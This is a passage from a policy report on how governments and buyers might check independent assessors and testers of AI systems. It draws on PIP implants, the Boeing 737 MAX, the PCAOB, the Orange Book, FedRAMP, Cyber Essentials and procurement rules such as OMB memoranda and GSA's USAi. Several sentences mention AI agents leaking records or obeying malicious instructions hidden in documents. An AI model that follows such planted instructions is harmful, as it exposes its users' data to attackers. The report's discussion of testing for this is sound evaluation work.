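In March 2010, after reports of ruptured implants, French regulators inspected PIP's factory themselves and found the industrial silicone. The company's purchase records might have exposed the fraud earlier, because it was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. Proposals to account for an AI developer's computing power rely on similar reasoning.

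TÜV said that PIP had deceived it too. The Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, though they had to act on evidence of a problem. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV negligent in 2021. Under the medical device regulation that the EU adopted in 2017, notified bodies must make surprise visits at least once every five years and test product samples. National authorities also vet notified bodies more strictly, and fewer qualified. In 2023 the EU extended its deadlines, partly because the notified bodies couldn't recheck all the existing devices in time.

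An auditor who certifies an AI developer's management system without testing a model is in much the same position as TÜV was.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do some of the checks on its behalf. Boeing's employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX, including approving the safety assessment of a new flight-control feature called MCAS.

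MCAS could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots, and it acted on readings from a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail's stabiliser at one time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about how MCAS worked, partly because Boeing had given it the information in fragments. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on pilot training. As a result, pilots' manuals didn't mention MCAS. Faulty sensor readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

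The employees who represented the FAA also depended on Boeing for their careers. The House transportation committee's 2020 investigation cites an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the people who act for it and introduced penalties for manufacturers that interfere with them. Manufacturers must also disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the FAA can't delegate some critical findings until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. Congress kept delegation because the FAA still lacked the staff to do without it. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against its employees who act for the FAA.

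Governments that require AI testing will face the same shortage of specialists, and may let developers' own staff do some of the testing. The MCAS case suggests that a regulator needs enough expertise to recognise when a change to the product makes an earlier approval unsafe to rely on. It would also need developers to report such changes, even if they seemed minor.

### What each remedy checks

Governments have four main ways to check assessors, and each examines something different.

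| Remedy | What it checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying professionals | A person's knowledge, skills and sometimes conduct | A skilled assessor works for a firm that sells quick, narrow assessments |
| Certifying methods | The procedure for a particular job, such as a bias audit | The assessor follows the procedure but leaves out the riskiest part of the system |
| Accrediting firms | A firm's competence, impartiality and consistency | A firm with good procedures gives in to an important client |
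| Statutory supervision | Finished assessments, backed by powers to punish | The supervisor lacks money, expertise or political support |

Suppose a qualified tester at an accredited firm uses an approved method to test a coding agent for data leaks. The agent leaks data through its email tool, which the developer has excluded from the test. Accreditors watch some assessments, but the firm usually knows they are there. A supervisor who picks a completed assessment and reads its file is more likely to ask about the email tool.

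The main American example is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of Enron and other accounting scandals. It registers the firms that audit listed companies, writes the standards for their audits, inspects their work, and can fine or bar them. It gets its money from compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers, so audit firms can't punish it by withholding payment. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, so auditors still have an incentive to be lenient, though the PCAOB's oversight counters it.

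The PCAOB is the only US regulator with inspection powers that must by law publish a report on every inspection, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026). It publishes more than 150 a year. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay confidential if the firm fixes the problems within a year, which gives firms a reason to act quickly.

There is some evidence that inspecting auditors works. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with those in countries that blocked them. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, but few other remedies have even this much evidence.

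The PCAOB has also faced a bill that would have abolished it and passed its functions to the securities regulator. MIAG (2025), an investor group, objected to the bill in May 2025. The PCAOB survived, but Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* reports that the dispute led to calls to overhaul how it oversees auditors, including its routine checks. A post on CLS Blue Sky Blog has since raised the question of whether the PCAOB's new board or the securities regulator is trying to weaken inspection findings about the largest firms.

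An equivalent for AI would also need agreed standards to inspect against. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement on the main risks. A supervisor could begin with simpler questions, such as whether the assessor had a financial tie to the client and whether its report disclosed what it left out.

### Britain's roadmap

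The British government considered certifying professionals, certifying methods and accrediting firms, but not a statutory supervisor. Its choice appears in the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published that September, which identifies four barriers in the market:

- **Quality:** Customers can't easily tell how good a service is. Certificates in AI assurance skills exist, but none came from an organisation that the national accreditation body, UKAS, had accredited.
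- **Skills:** Assessors may need to understand machine learning, law, governance and the client's industry. Firms rely on in-house training because outside courses are expensive or impractical.
- **Access to information:** Clients may withhold training data or models to protect commercial secrets. Some don't know what an assessor needs and fear sharing too much.
- **Innovation:** New AI capabilities need new tests, but firms have little incentive to invest in them and few places to work on them with developers.

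The government judged that certifying or registering individual professionals had the most potential in the near term. It looked to the UK Cyber Security Council as an example, which sets standards of competence for people who work in cybersecurity. But it thought even certification or registration would be premature without a code of ethics and an agreed list of skills.

The government deferred certifying methods because best practice was still emerging, and a certificate might imply agreement where there was none. Assessors also combine methods differently for each client, and certification can be slow and expensive. The government cited a survey in which approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, took an average of six months to a year.

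Accreditation of assurance firms had to wait because their services vary so much that common requirements would be hard to write, and because there were few standards to accredit them against. UKAS was already piloting accreditation for bodies that certify AI management systems to ISO/IEC 42001. The American accreditation body ANAB had granted its first such accreditation in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba. The roadmap doesn't cover certification of AI products.

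The government promised a consortium that would write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and map what information assessors need for each type of service. A registration or certification scheme for professionals could follow, perhaps starting with auditors. The government also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, which would open for applications in spring 2026.

These measures address a shortage of skills, but they do much less to prevent lenient assessments. Arthur Andersen had plenty of qualified accountants when it approved Enron's books. A professional code might help an assessor refuse an improper request, particularly if breaking the code could end a career, but this one will be voluntary and the client will still choose the firm. The government also relies mainly on guidelines to deal with clients' secrecy, although it says it will explore ways to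 put those guidelines into practice.

DSIT has now convened the consortium for an initial year, led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT. Founding members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the National Physical Laboratory, which is setting up a Centre for AI Measurement. techUK leads an industry advisory group. At the launch, the government announced the consortium's tasks but no completed work.

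Some consortium members have a financial interest in the result. BCS had already called for AI assurance professionals to register, and it sells professional qualifications. BSI sells an algorithm auditing service, which the roadmap presents as an example of good process. Excluding these members would be a mistake because they have much of the relevant experience, but the consortium would be more credible if someone without a service to sell decided how demanding the scheme should be.

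The fund's progress is harder to judge. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), a database entry last updated in late July, lists the fund as active and focused on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy, but names no recipients. Neither the fund nor the consortium has its own legislation, so a new government could end either without Parliament's approval.

The roadmap also raises the government's forecast for the whole assurance market in 2035 to £18.8 billion, from the £6.53 billion it gave a year earlier. The higher forecast assumes that Britain removes the barriers to wider AI adoption.

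### American proposals

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has proposed a much bigger change to assessors' incentives than the British government has. Its Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, proposed in September 2026, would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from industry and assign auditors to developers. The federal government would oversee the audit firms directly. Developers could no longer choose a lenient firm, which would address the main cause of the problem.

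Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer a clearinghouse under federal oversight to testing by a federal agency because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened agencies' independence and expertise. That worry is reasonable, but the clearinghouse would be open to some of the same political pressure. They also cite aircraft as an example of independent testing, though Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX.

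A bigger weakness is that developers would pay the fees voluntarily. If the audits are voluntary too, the developers with the most to hide have the most reason to avoid them. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring a clearinghouse audit for something developers want, such as government contracts.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a simpler arrangement, in which AI companies pay into a pooled fund. An assessor's income would then depend less on any one developer's payment. Developers could still influence the fund if they controlled its budget, so the plan also calls for robust governance. Assessors would have to show a record of red-teaming and strong internal security, and would use methods from an approved list.

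Others want states to license private "independent verification organisations". For example, under SB 813, a California bill from 2025, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI developers and could withdraw the designation from those that did the job badly. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would have some protection if someone later sued them for harm. Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, argues in its *Congressional Briefing* for building an assurance market before a crisis forces one into existence.

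Competition between licensed verifiers could produce better tests, such as cheaper ways to measure the same risk, but verifiers might also win clients by being lenient. Leniency is more dangerous if certification gives developers legal protection, because a certificate could then weaken an injured person's case as well as mislead buyers. The effect of competition would depend largely on whether the state compared certified developers' later safety records and acted against verifiers whose clients did badly.

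A more modest idea is a public register. A 2025 draft of a bill before the California Legislature, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and let people report misconduct. The agency would keep certain reports for ten years after an auditor left the register. Edelman had similarly proposed that regulators collect complaints about website seals or make certifiers publish them. A register wouldn't show that an auditor was competent, but it could make repeated complaints harder to ignore.

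### What the assurance profession is selling

Accountants already have licences, independence rules and a system in which firms review one another's work. An official of the AICPA, their American professional body, says in the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* that they are "really well positioned" to assess AI, though the AICPA represents the people who would do this work. Its reviewers have had to look harder at existing technology audits. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA has issued guidance on quality risks in SOC 2 engagements, in which accountants report on a company's controls over customer data.

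In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint product with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up. The product combines a SOC 2 examination with certification to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It is in a pilot phase, and a full launch is expected in early 2027.

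AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls on matters such as security, reliability and data privacy. Zeltser explains that outside firms audit a company once a year and AIUC runs technical tests every quarter. The quarterly tests are an advantage over a management certificate because they recheck the agent as it changes.

But AIUC has several roles that conformity assessors would normally separate. It launched the standard, runs the quarterly tests and, according to Schellman, sells certification, auditing and insurance. Schellman was the first firm accredited to audit against AIUC-1, and its chief executive, Desai, recommends the joint product as "a promising step". KPMG has had one of its AI agents certified and is joining the group that helps shape the standard. AIUC's co-founder spoke of "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship" with KPMG.

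None of this shows that AIUC's tests are lenient. Its insurance business could make them stricter, because careless certification will cost AIUC money if it has to pay when a certified agent leaks data. This incentive works only if AIUC keeps a substantial share of the risk and the policy covers harm to the people whose data leaked as well as the loss to the company that bought the agent.

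## Government as user and buyer of tested AI

Governments that use AI, like insurers such as AIUC, have a reason to want accurate assessments of it. If an agent leaks tax records, the department that bought it has to deal with the consequences.

Governments can turn this interest into influence in two ways. They can test the AI their own departments use and publish how they did it, which gives hospitals, banks and local councils a method to copy. Or they can refuse to buy a product that hasn't passed a test or earned a certificate, as the health ministry did in the coding agent example. Publishing mainly helps buyers who already want to test. Refusing to buy puts pressure on the developer, provided the developer wants the contract and officials keep refusing even when they badly want the product.

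### American rules for agencies' own AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to manage the AI they use. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces these rules to a decade of advocacy by civil society, academics and industry. The Biden administration required agencies to have minimum practices in place before using AI, and the Trump administration kept that basic requirement.

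The current version, memorandum M-25-21 from April 2025, focuses on "high-impact" uses, broadly those where an AI system's output is a main basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, agencies must test such systems before deployment, monitor them afterwards and keep humans in charge. They had 365 days to document their compliance. An agency can waive a requirement but must report the waiver to OMB and disclose it publicly.

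An agency that can't inspect a vendor's model may test it by sending it queries and checking the answers. OMB's memorandum leaves the choice of test and the pass mark to the agency. It applies to the government, not the private sector, as AGORA records in *Memo 25-21*, so a developer whose model does badly hasn't broken any rule. The developer may lose a customer, or the agency may grant a waiver.

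Agencies have a growing amount of AI to test. Their use of it reportedly more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO recommended that agencies collect and share what they learn from each purchase, which would keep some of them from repeating one another's mistakes.

### USAi and the agreement with CAISI

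The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the federal government, does some of this testing centrally. In August 2025 it launched USAi, a platform it called an "evaluation suite". Agencies can use it to try models from several companies before they buy.

*GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies* quotes an official who told FedScoop that GSA staff evaluate each model in three ways before offering it. The first evaluation tests safety, such as whether the model produces hate speech. The second measures how well it answers questions, and the third is red-teaming. Agency administrators can see the results and compare models on cost, speed, usability and sensitivity to bias.

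Bordoloi (2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said in February that the agency owed the public "some transparency" about whether the platform was working, and promised a report (Nextgov/FCW, *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says*, 2026). The data he described cover which agencies use which tools, how many people use them and how the tools affect agencies' work, but a private buyer would learn more from the evaluations themselves.

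In March 2026 GSA signed an agreement with CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, to improve the tests. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes planned guidelines for assessing AI before deployment and tools for measuring how well it works afterwards. The two agencies also planned common benchmarks, checklists and research with federal workers, according to Washington Technology's *GSA, NIST partner to craft evaluation standards for AI tools*. The research could be the most useful part, because it would measure performance on the jobs people actually do. The agreement offers agencies help with evaluation but sets no pass mark for developers.

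GSA has also begun charging for USAi. In October 2026 Ryan Palmer, one of its AI officials, told agencies that GSA would save them months of work by handling the "boring" acquisition and testing issues (FedScoop, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*, 2026). Central testing is sensible, since 40 agencies don't each need to evaluate the same model. But because USAi needs paying users, GSA also has a reason to keep popular models available and might hesitate to drop one that tested badly.

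### What vendors must hand over

OMB's main rule for vendors of large language models comes from President Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI". It requires models bought by the government to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies must ask each vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
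- a model, system or data card, which typically describes training, known risks and benchmark scores
- tutorials or guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

Frontier developers already produce most of this material for other customers, so complying with the rule takes little new work. Agencies may also request the results of bias evaluations, information about red-teaming and details of training done abroad, but they don't have to request these or check any of the material with their own tests. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

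GSA went further in a contract clause that became mandatory for its new AI contracts on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run automated assessments of a vendor's model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". The vendor must also give notice within seven days of any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or makes its outputs less truthful. This partly addresses the problem of the coding agent whose maker replaced the model six weeks after certification, but the vendor decides which changes are material.

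The clause lets the government suspend a model at any time, whereas an earlier draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed its performance problems. A developer that can lose its contract for any reason may put its effort into staying on good terms with officials rather than meeting a specific target, such as keeping leaks below two in 1,000 runs. The government can also assess models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will (*‘Hallelujah’*, 2026) "could mean very different things to different people".

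The federal government has already used its buying power to press a developer to loosen its restrictions rather than tighten them. In early 2026 all federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute in which the Pentagon reportedly insisted on using the company's model for "all lawful purposes" (Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*). By October GSA had signed an expanded agreement with Anthropic.

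### Britain's framework and a defence rule

British officials have written a fuller account of how to test government AI, but no one has to follow it. Testers from several departments met in March 2025 and published a first version in June. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a post from the government's central digital office, describes 11 principles, a list of qualities to test, guidance for each stage of a project and test modules that teams can combine.

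The framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, tells teams to retest whenever the data or the model changes and to match the depth of testing to the risk. It also tells teams testing an AI agent to check that the agent hands over to a human when it reaches its limits. The framework is meant to set a "minimum baseline", but it is described as "not a checklist or a rigid standard" and departments can adapt it. Two departments could therefore follow it and reach different verdicts on the same product. That flexibility probably helped the framework win support across government, but it gives vendors no fixed requirement to build to.

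Defence ministries tend to be stricter, at least about weapons. OMB exempts national security systems from its purchasing memorandum and refers to separate policies, including the US defence department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires realistic testing of hardware and software. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, the department must test it again. The directive does not cover office chatbots, even those that military planners use.

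| Arrangement | Compulsory | Advised or optional | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| US high-impact AI memorandum | Agencies test before use and monitor afterwards | Choice of test and pass mark | Waivers |
| USAi and the CAISI agreement | Nothing for agencies; GSA screens the models it offers | Guidelines, benchmarks and checklists | General descriptions; a report on USAi promised |
| US language model memorandum | Agencies request four kinds of information | Evaluation results and details of training | Whatever the developer publishes |
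| GSA contract clause | Vendors report weakened safeguards within seven days | Government testing of the model | The clause's terms |
| UK testing framework | Nothing | All of it | The methods |
| US directive on autonomous weapons | Testing and, for most systems, two senior reviews | – | The directive, but not the test results |

Neither government makes an outside evaluation of a frontier model's behaviour a general condition of sale. The US government tried such a condition in computer security, and that experience may help show what one could achieve for AI.

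### The Orange Book

In the 1970s the American military wanted to keep secret and ordinary files on the same computer without letting users see files above their clearance. It first paid for research into specially built secure systems. Late in the decade it decided instead to publish security criteria, let industry build commercial products, and have the National Security Agency (NSA) evaluate them against the criteria. The criteria appeared in August 1983 as the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book.

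*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) is the most detailed history. Lipner worked on the early Air Force research, reviewed the criteria before publication and later ran Microsoft's programme for developing secure software. The last column of the table totals Lipner's yearly figures, which include repeat evaluations of the same product.

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
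|---|---|---|
| D | None; the product has not qualified for a higher class | – |
| C1 | Users can control who sees their files | 1 |
| C2 | Finer control, with a record of what each user does | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels such as "Secret", which users can't override | 28 |
| B2 | Stricter enforcement of labels and a more structured design | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse and test thoroughly | 5 |
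| A1 | Mathematical verification of the design | 4 |

Officials expected vendors to qualify at C2, add labels to reach B1, and then move on to the demanding classes. They assumed private companies would want labels too, but few did. Labels suited armies, which sort information by clearance, but they made everyday tasks such as email very awkward. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had qualified at B2 or above. Digital Equipment cancelled its own high-security system that year because too few customers wanted it, and IBM gave away a B2 product instead of continuing to market it.

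Vendors also found the evaluations slow and hard to predict. One evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". An early draft of the criteria had listed IBM's access-control product, RACF, as an example of C2, but the evaluators gave it only C1. People at the time attributed the lower rating to the risk that a new file might contain remnants of a deleted one. The Orange Book required little documentation at C2, yet by the mid-1980s evaluators wanted detailed design documents at that level. Vendors hired people to write these documents, which satisfied the evaluators but did not help the engineers.

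The NSA's evaluators also started their main examination only after the vendor had built the product, which delayed its release. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) proposed having independent experts check the design early, then letting the vendor sell the product while someone tracked security failures in real use. Early customers would have taken more risk, but evaluators would have learned from actual incidents. Testers of AI models face a similar choice between a long examination before release and a shorter one followed by close monitoring.

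### "C2 by '92" and the buyers who ignored it

In 1987 the government tried to create demand for systems rated C2 by telling agencies that handled national security information to use them. The policy's slogan was "C2 by '92". Measured by completed evaluations, it worked. Vendors completed six in 1992 and 17 in 1994, compared with two or three a year from 1984 to 1989. Lipner writes that it became hard for an agency to buy a commercial operating system that had not gone through a C2 evaluation.

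However, the version an agency installed was often not the one the NSA had rated. The NSA gave Windows NT its C2 rating on 31 July 1995. By September the defence department had bought nearly 100,000 copies over three years, according to Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995), so it must have bought most of them before the rating. Someone with access to a rated machine could also start it from a floppy disk and read its files, bypassing Windows' security features.

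The rating covered version 3.5, and only when it had no network connection. FCW's *DOD ignores security policy* (1998) reports that the Navy then chose version 4.0 for its ships and shore bases, although the NSA had not finished evaluating it. Captain Dan Galik, who managed the Navy's information security programme, said the new version had the same security features as the old one and that the Navy needed a network. Commercial users had largely ignored the rated version.

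The Navy's decision was understandable, because following the rule would have meant equipping a modern fleet with isolated computers running old software. But the purchase also showed vendors that they could win a large contract while the evaluation was still under way. Sun Microsystems, Microsoft's main rival in this market, had already stopped submitting products to the NSA, complaining that testing took years and that each version was obsolete by the time the agency approved it.

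The policy did have some lasting effects. Most major vendors sought a C2 rating for their operating systems, and the features C2 required are now standard. According to the National Academies, many people in the field credited government policy with making secure systems more available. Lipner considers it an open question whether vendors would have added those features anyway. Networks and shared computers were spreading, and private customers also needed passwords and records of who had done what. The government mostly failed to get features that private customers didn't want, such as labels. Lipner concludes that government was too small a market to change how vendors built their products.

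### Common Criteria and commercial laboratories

Other countries had meanwhile created their own schemes, and vendors grew tired of paying for separate evaluations in America and Europe. At the end of the 1990s governments replaced both schemes with the Common Criteria, an international standard under which member countries accept one another's results. GAO's *Information Assurance* explains that in the United States the NSA and NIST set up a partnership that relied on accredited laboratories to evaluate products for national security systems.

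Private laboratories reduced the delay. Sun said testing took months in England, where the NSA had taken years. But evaluations remained expensive. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, cites 2006 GAO figures showing that an evaluation at the middle level of assurance took nine to 25 months and cost $150,000 to $350,000. The vendor also chose and paid the laboratory, an arrangement that had led to false pollution readings in Gujarat.

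Most companies did not use the scheme. Smith checked product reviews in security magazines from 2003 and 2004 and found that only about 3% to 6% of the products had been evaluated. The share was nearer 20% for firewalls, which people buy specifically for security. Smith says these are rough estimates because it is unclear exactly what counts as a separate product. Many vendors tried one evaluation and never sought another. Others built up the staff and paperwork and continued to have products evaluated, so the scheme did change the practices of companies for which certification was a regular part of business.

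Certificates were a poor guide to how well products withstood attack. From the late 1990s, independent researchers found many flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products fared no better than others. In 2014 the American scheme said that broad evaluations of operating systems did not provide enough security to justify their cost, and replaced them with narrower tests of specific features. Government purchasing had spread evaluations that were expensive for vendors and apparently gave buyers little protection.

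### FedRAMP

The US government applied the same idea to cloud computing, with more success. Since 2011 its FedRAMP programme has set security requirements for cloud services that federal agencies use. There are usually several hundred requirements at the most common level. The provider documents how it meets them, and an accredited assessor checks that it does. Once one agency has approved the service, other agencies can reuse the evidence.

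GAO reported in 2024 that estimates of an authorisation's cost ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, and the process often took more than a year. A provider also usually needed an agency to sponsor it, so a small company with no government customers had trouble qualifying to sell to the government. Large providers could spread the cost over many contracts, which protected them from some competitors.

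Agencies also ignored this rule. In a 2019 GAO survey, 15 of 24 large agencies said they used cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorised, and one used 90 such services. GAO found that OMB was not properly monitoring whether agencies complied. But the number of authorisations that agencies relied on more than doubled between 2017 and 2019, so most large cloud providers still had good reason to take part.

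In March 2025 GSA began an overhaul called FedRAMP 20x, which is meant to replace long written descriptions with automated checks that a provider can run continuously. Providers in its first pilot didn't need a sponsor. By July GSA had completed 114 authorisations that financial year, compared with 49 in all of the previous one, and reported that reviews were taking about five weeks. Much of that increase came from clearing the backlog under the old process, so it isn't yet evidence that automated checks are as reliable as the assessors' work. GSA also gave priority to AI chat services for federal workers.

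FedRAMP shows that a government can get very large technology companies to be assessed if it buys enough from them. It is less clear that other customers benefited. Amazon and Microsoft run separate cloud regions for government, which lets them meet federal requirements without changing the service they sell to everyone else. A FedRAMP authorisation covers the security of the computing service and is little evidence of how a model behaves. An AI agent could run on an authorised cloud and still email client records to an attacker who had hidden instructions in a document.

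### Cyber Essentials and the problem of selection

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, which began in 2014, requires much less. An organisation certifies that it has five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, controls on who has access, defences against malware, and prompt software updates. At the basic level, which costs a few hundred pounds, it fills in a questionnaire that an outside body checks. At the "Plus" level, an assessor tests its systems. Companies need a certificate for some central government contracts, mainly those that involve personal or sensitive information.

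Certification costs a few hundred pounds, and the government says that organisations with these protections make 92% fewer claims on cyber insurance. The protections may not account for the whole difference, because a company that volunteers for a security certificate probably cares more about security than one that doesn't.

Suppose uncertified firms make 25 claims a year per 1,000 firms and certified firms make two, which is 92% fewer. Certification may have prevented a smaller share of claims than that, because the certified firms may have been more careful to begin with. If they would have made ten claims without the scheme, certification prevented eight of them, or 80%. If they would have made four, it prevented half, and if they would have made two, it prevented none.

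The insurance may add to the difference. Small British organisations that certify their whole business can get a basic policy included in the price. Some may never claim because they forget they have it or suffer losses it doesn't cover. If the comparison includes these policies, it will overstate how much safer the certified organisations are.

Other evidence suggests that the protections do help. Researchers at Lancaster University examined whether the five protections would stop attackers from exploiting 200 known vulnerabilities in small firms. The protections stopped nearly all of these attacks, although some only partly. The researchers did not test whether certified firms have the protections in place, and a firm can fill in the questionnaire carelessly.

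St James's Place, a wealth management company, required the roughly 2,800 firms in its network to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, and reported that security incidents then fell by about 80%. This is more persuasive than the insurance figure because every firm had to join, so careful firms could not select themselves into the scheme. There was no comparison group, however, so other improvements may have contributed to the fall.

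The scheme has done less well at setting industry practice. Cyber Essentials has been a condition of some public contracts for more than ten years, but most businesses never bid for those contracts, and only 3% of businesses in the government's 2025 survey said they followed the scheme.

### Whether frontier developers need the government's business

Purchasing seems to have worked best where the government made up a large share of a company's sales, assessors could keep up with new products, and officials granted few exceptions. It also helped when private customers wanted the same thing. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

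Government is a small part of the market. About 500 federal, state and local government organisations use Claude, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), while the company reported more than 300,000 business customers in September 2025. Anthropic's new agreement gives governments a 40% discount, which the company expects to save them $1 billion. If that saving comes entirely from the discount, governments would pay about $1.5 billion over an unspecified period. That revenue is worth having, but Anthropic earns most of its money from other customers.

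In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1 a year, so losing that income would not have worried either company. OpenAI has since agreed to a deal that charges agencies by use until 2028 (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). As agencies use more AI, the threat to stop buying will put more pressure on suppliers.

Revenue may understate the government's influence, though. The companies were willing to work for $1 because they wanted something else, such as a foothold in a growing market or a reputation that reassures banks and hospitals. If the government publicly refused to buy a company's AI on security grounds, it could frighten off private customers too. GSA has so far used much of its bargaining power to get lower prices. It could offer to pay more, or commit to buying for longer, in return for independent tests.

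AI testers can partly solve the problem of speed. An evaluation of nine to 25 months would be useless for models that developers replace every few months, and the Navy's choice of Windows shows that buyers may pass over an approved version that is out of date. But UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 within a week of its release, and automated tests could run again each time a vendor reported a change under GSA's seven-day rule. Orange Book evaluations were slow because of the documents and the arguments over what the criteria meant. A government that demanded hundreds of pages about each AI model would cause similar delays.

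Exceptions will be harder to control. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so an agency that rejects one on test results may have to accept a weaker product. Officials under pressure to adopt AI quickly will find reasons to grant a waiver. The rule that agencies must disclose waivers for high-impact uses is an improvement on the 1990s, when it took a journalist to find out what the Navy was buying. But the rule doesn't apply to national security systems, where the pressure to use the best available model is probably strongest.

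A developer could also meet a government requirement with a separate product, as Anthropic already sells Claude for Government. Separate filters and servers are fairly cheap to build, so improvements to them might never reach other customers. Training a second frontier model is extremely expensive, so requirements for the model itself, such as how often it follows malicious instructions hidden in a document, would be more likely to change the model that all customers use.

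### Private buyers and insurers

Private companies could make up for the government's small share of the market by asking for the same tests. In cybersecurity, six large British banks pledged in 2024 to promote Cyber Essentials in their supply chains, and a US organisation now called GovRAMP adapted FedRAMP for state and local governments. Copying a public requirement saves a buyer from having to write its own, and a vendor that has already passed can offer the same evidence to its next customer.

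Private buyers are more likely to copy a government requirement that deals with their own problems. Banks, like the government, care whether an AI agent leaks records or obeys hidden instructions. They have less reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because most of the harm would fall on other people. The government would be more or less the only buyer to require such tests, as it was with security labels.

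Insurers can put more pressure on companies than most buyers can, because they can charge more for poor practice. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, many cyber insurers refused to cover companies, or charged them more, if they lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. This gave ordinary companies a financial reason to adopt a protection that security experts had recommended for years. The insurers had many similar claims to learn from, and the protection was cheap and easy to check.

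Insurers that cover AI have few past claims to learn from, and each new model may fail differently from the last. A flaw in a popular model could also affect thousands of policyholders on the same day, whereas insurers prefer losses that happen independently. Some therefore avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. A company that loses its cover this way has a reason to be careful, but it doesn't learn which model is safer.

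Government testing could help insurers set prices. If CAISI or GSA published comparable results for each model version, insurers could check whether models that did badly in the tests led to more claims, and price policies accordingly. Companies that use AI would then have a reason to choose safer models, which would affect developers' private-sector sales. This would require GSA to publish the evaluations it currently shows to agency administrators, and insurers to share claims data they normally keep to themselves.

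## Published scores: crash tests, face recognition and AI

If GSA published the evaluations it now shows to agency administrators, insurers and anyone choosing a model could compare the scores. Some buyers would switch to a better product, and a developer with a bad score could find out what its rivals had done and copy them. Its engineers would also have a target score, which makes it easier to get money for safety work, sometimes before the company has lost any sales. The government would not have to order any of this. Testers of cars and face recognition software have relied on these effects for decades, so there is some evidence on how well they work.

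### Crash ratings and real crashes

The US government has published crash-test results since the 1979 model year. Its road safety agency, NHTSA, drove cars head-on into a rigid wall at 35 mph, 5 mph faster than the law then required for crash tests. NHTSA later converted the results into ratings of one to five stars, which carmakers must now print on each new car's window sticker. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, runs its own tests and rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Both generally buy their test cars from dealers, so a carmaker can't send in a specially strengthened one.

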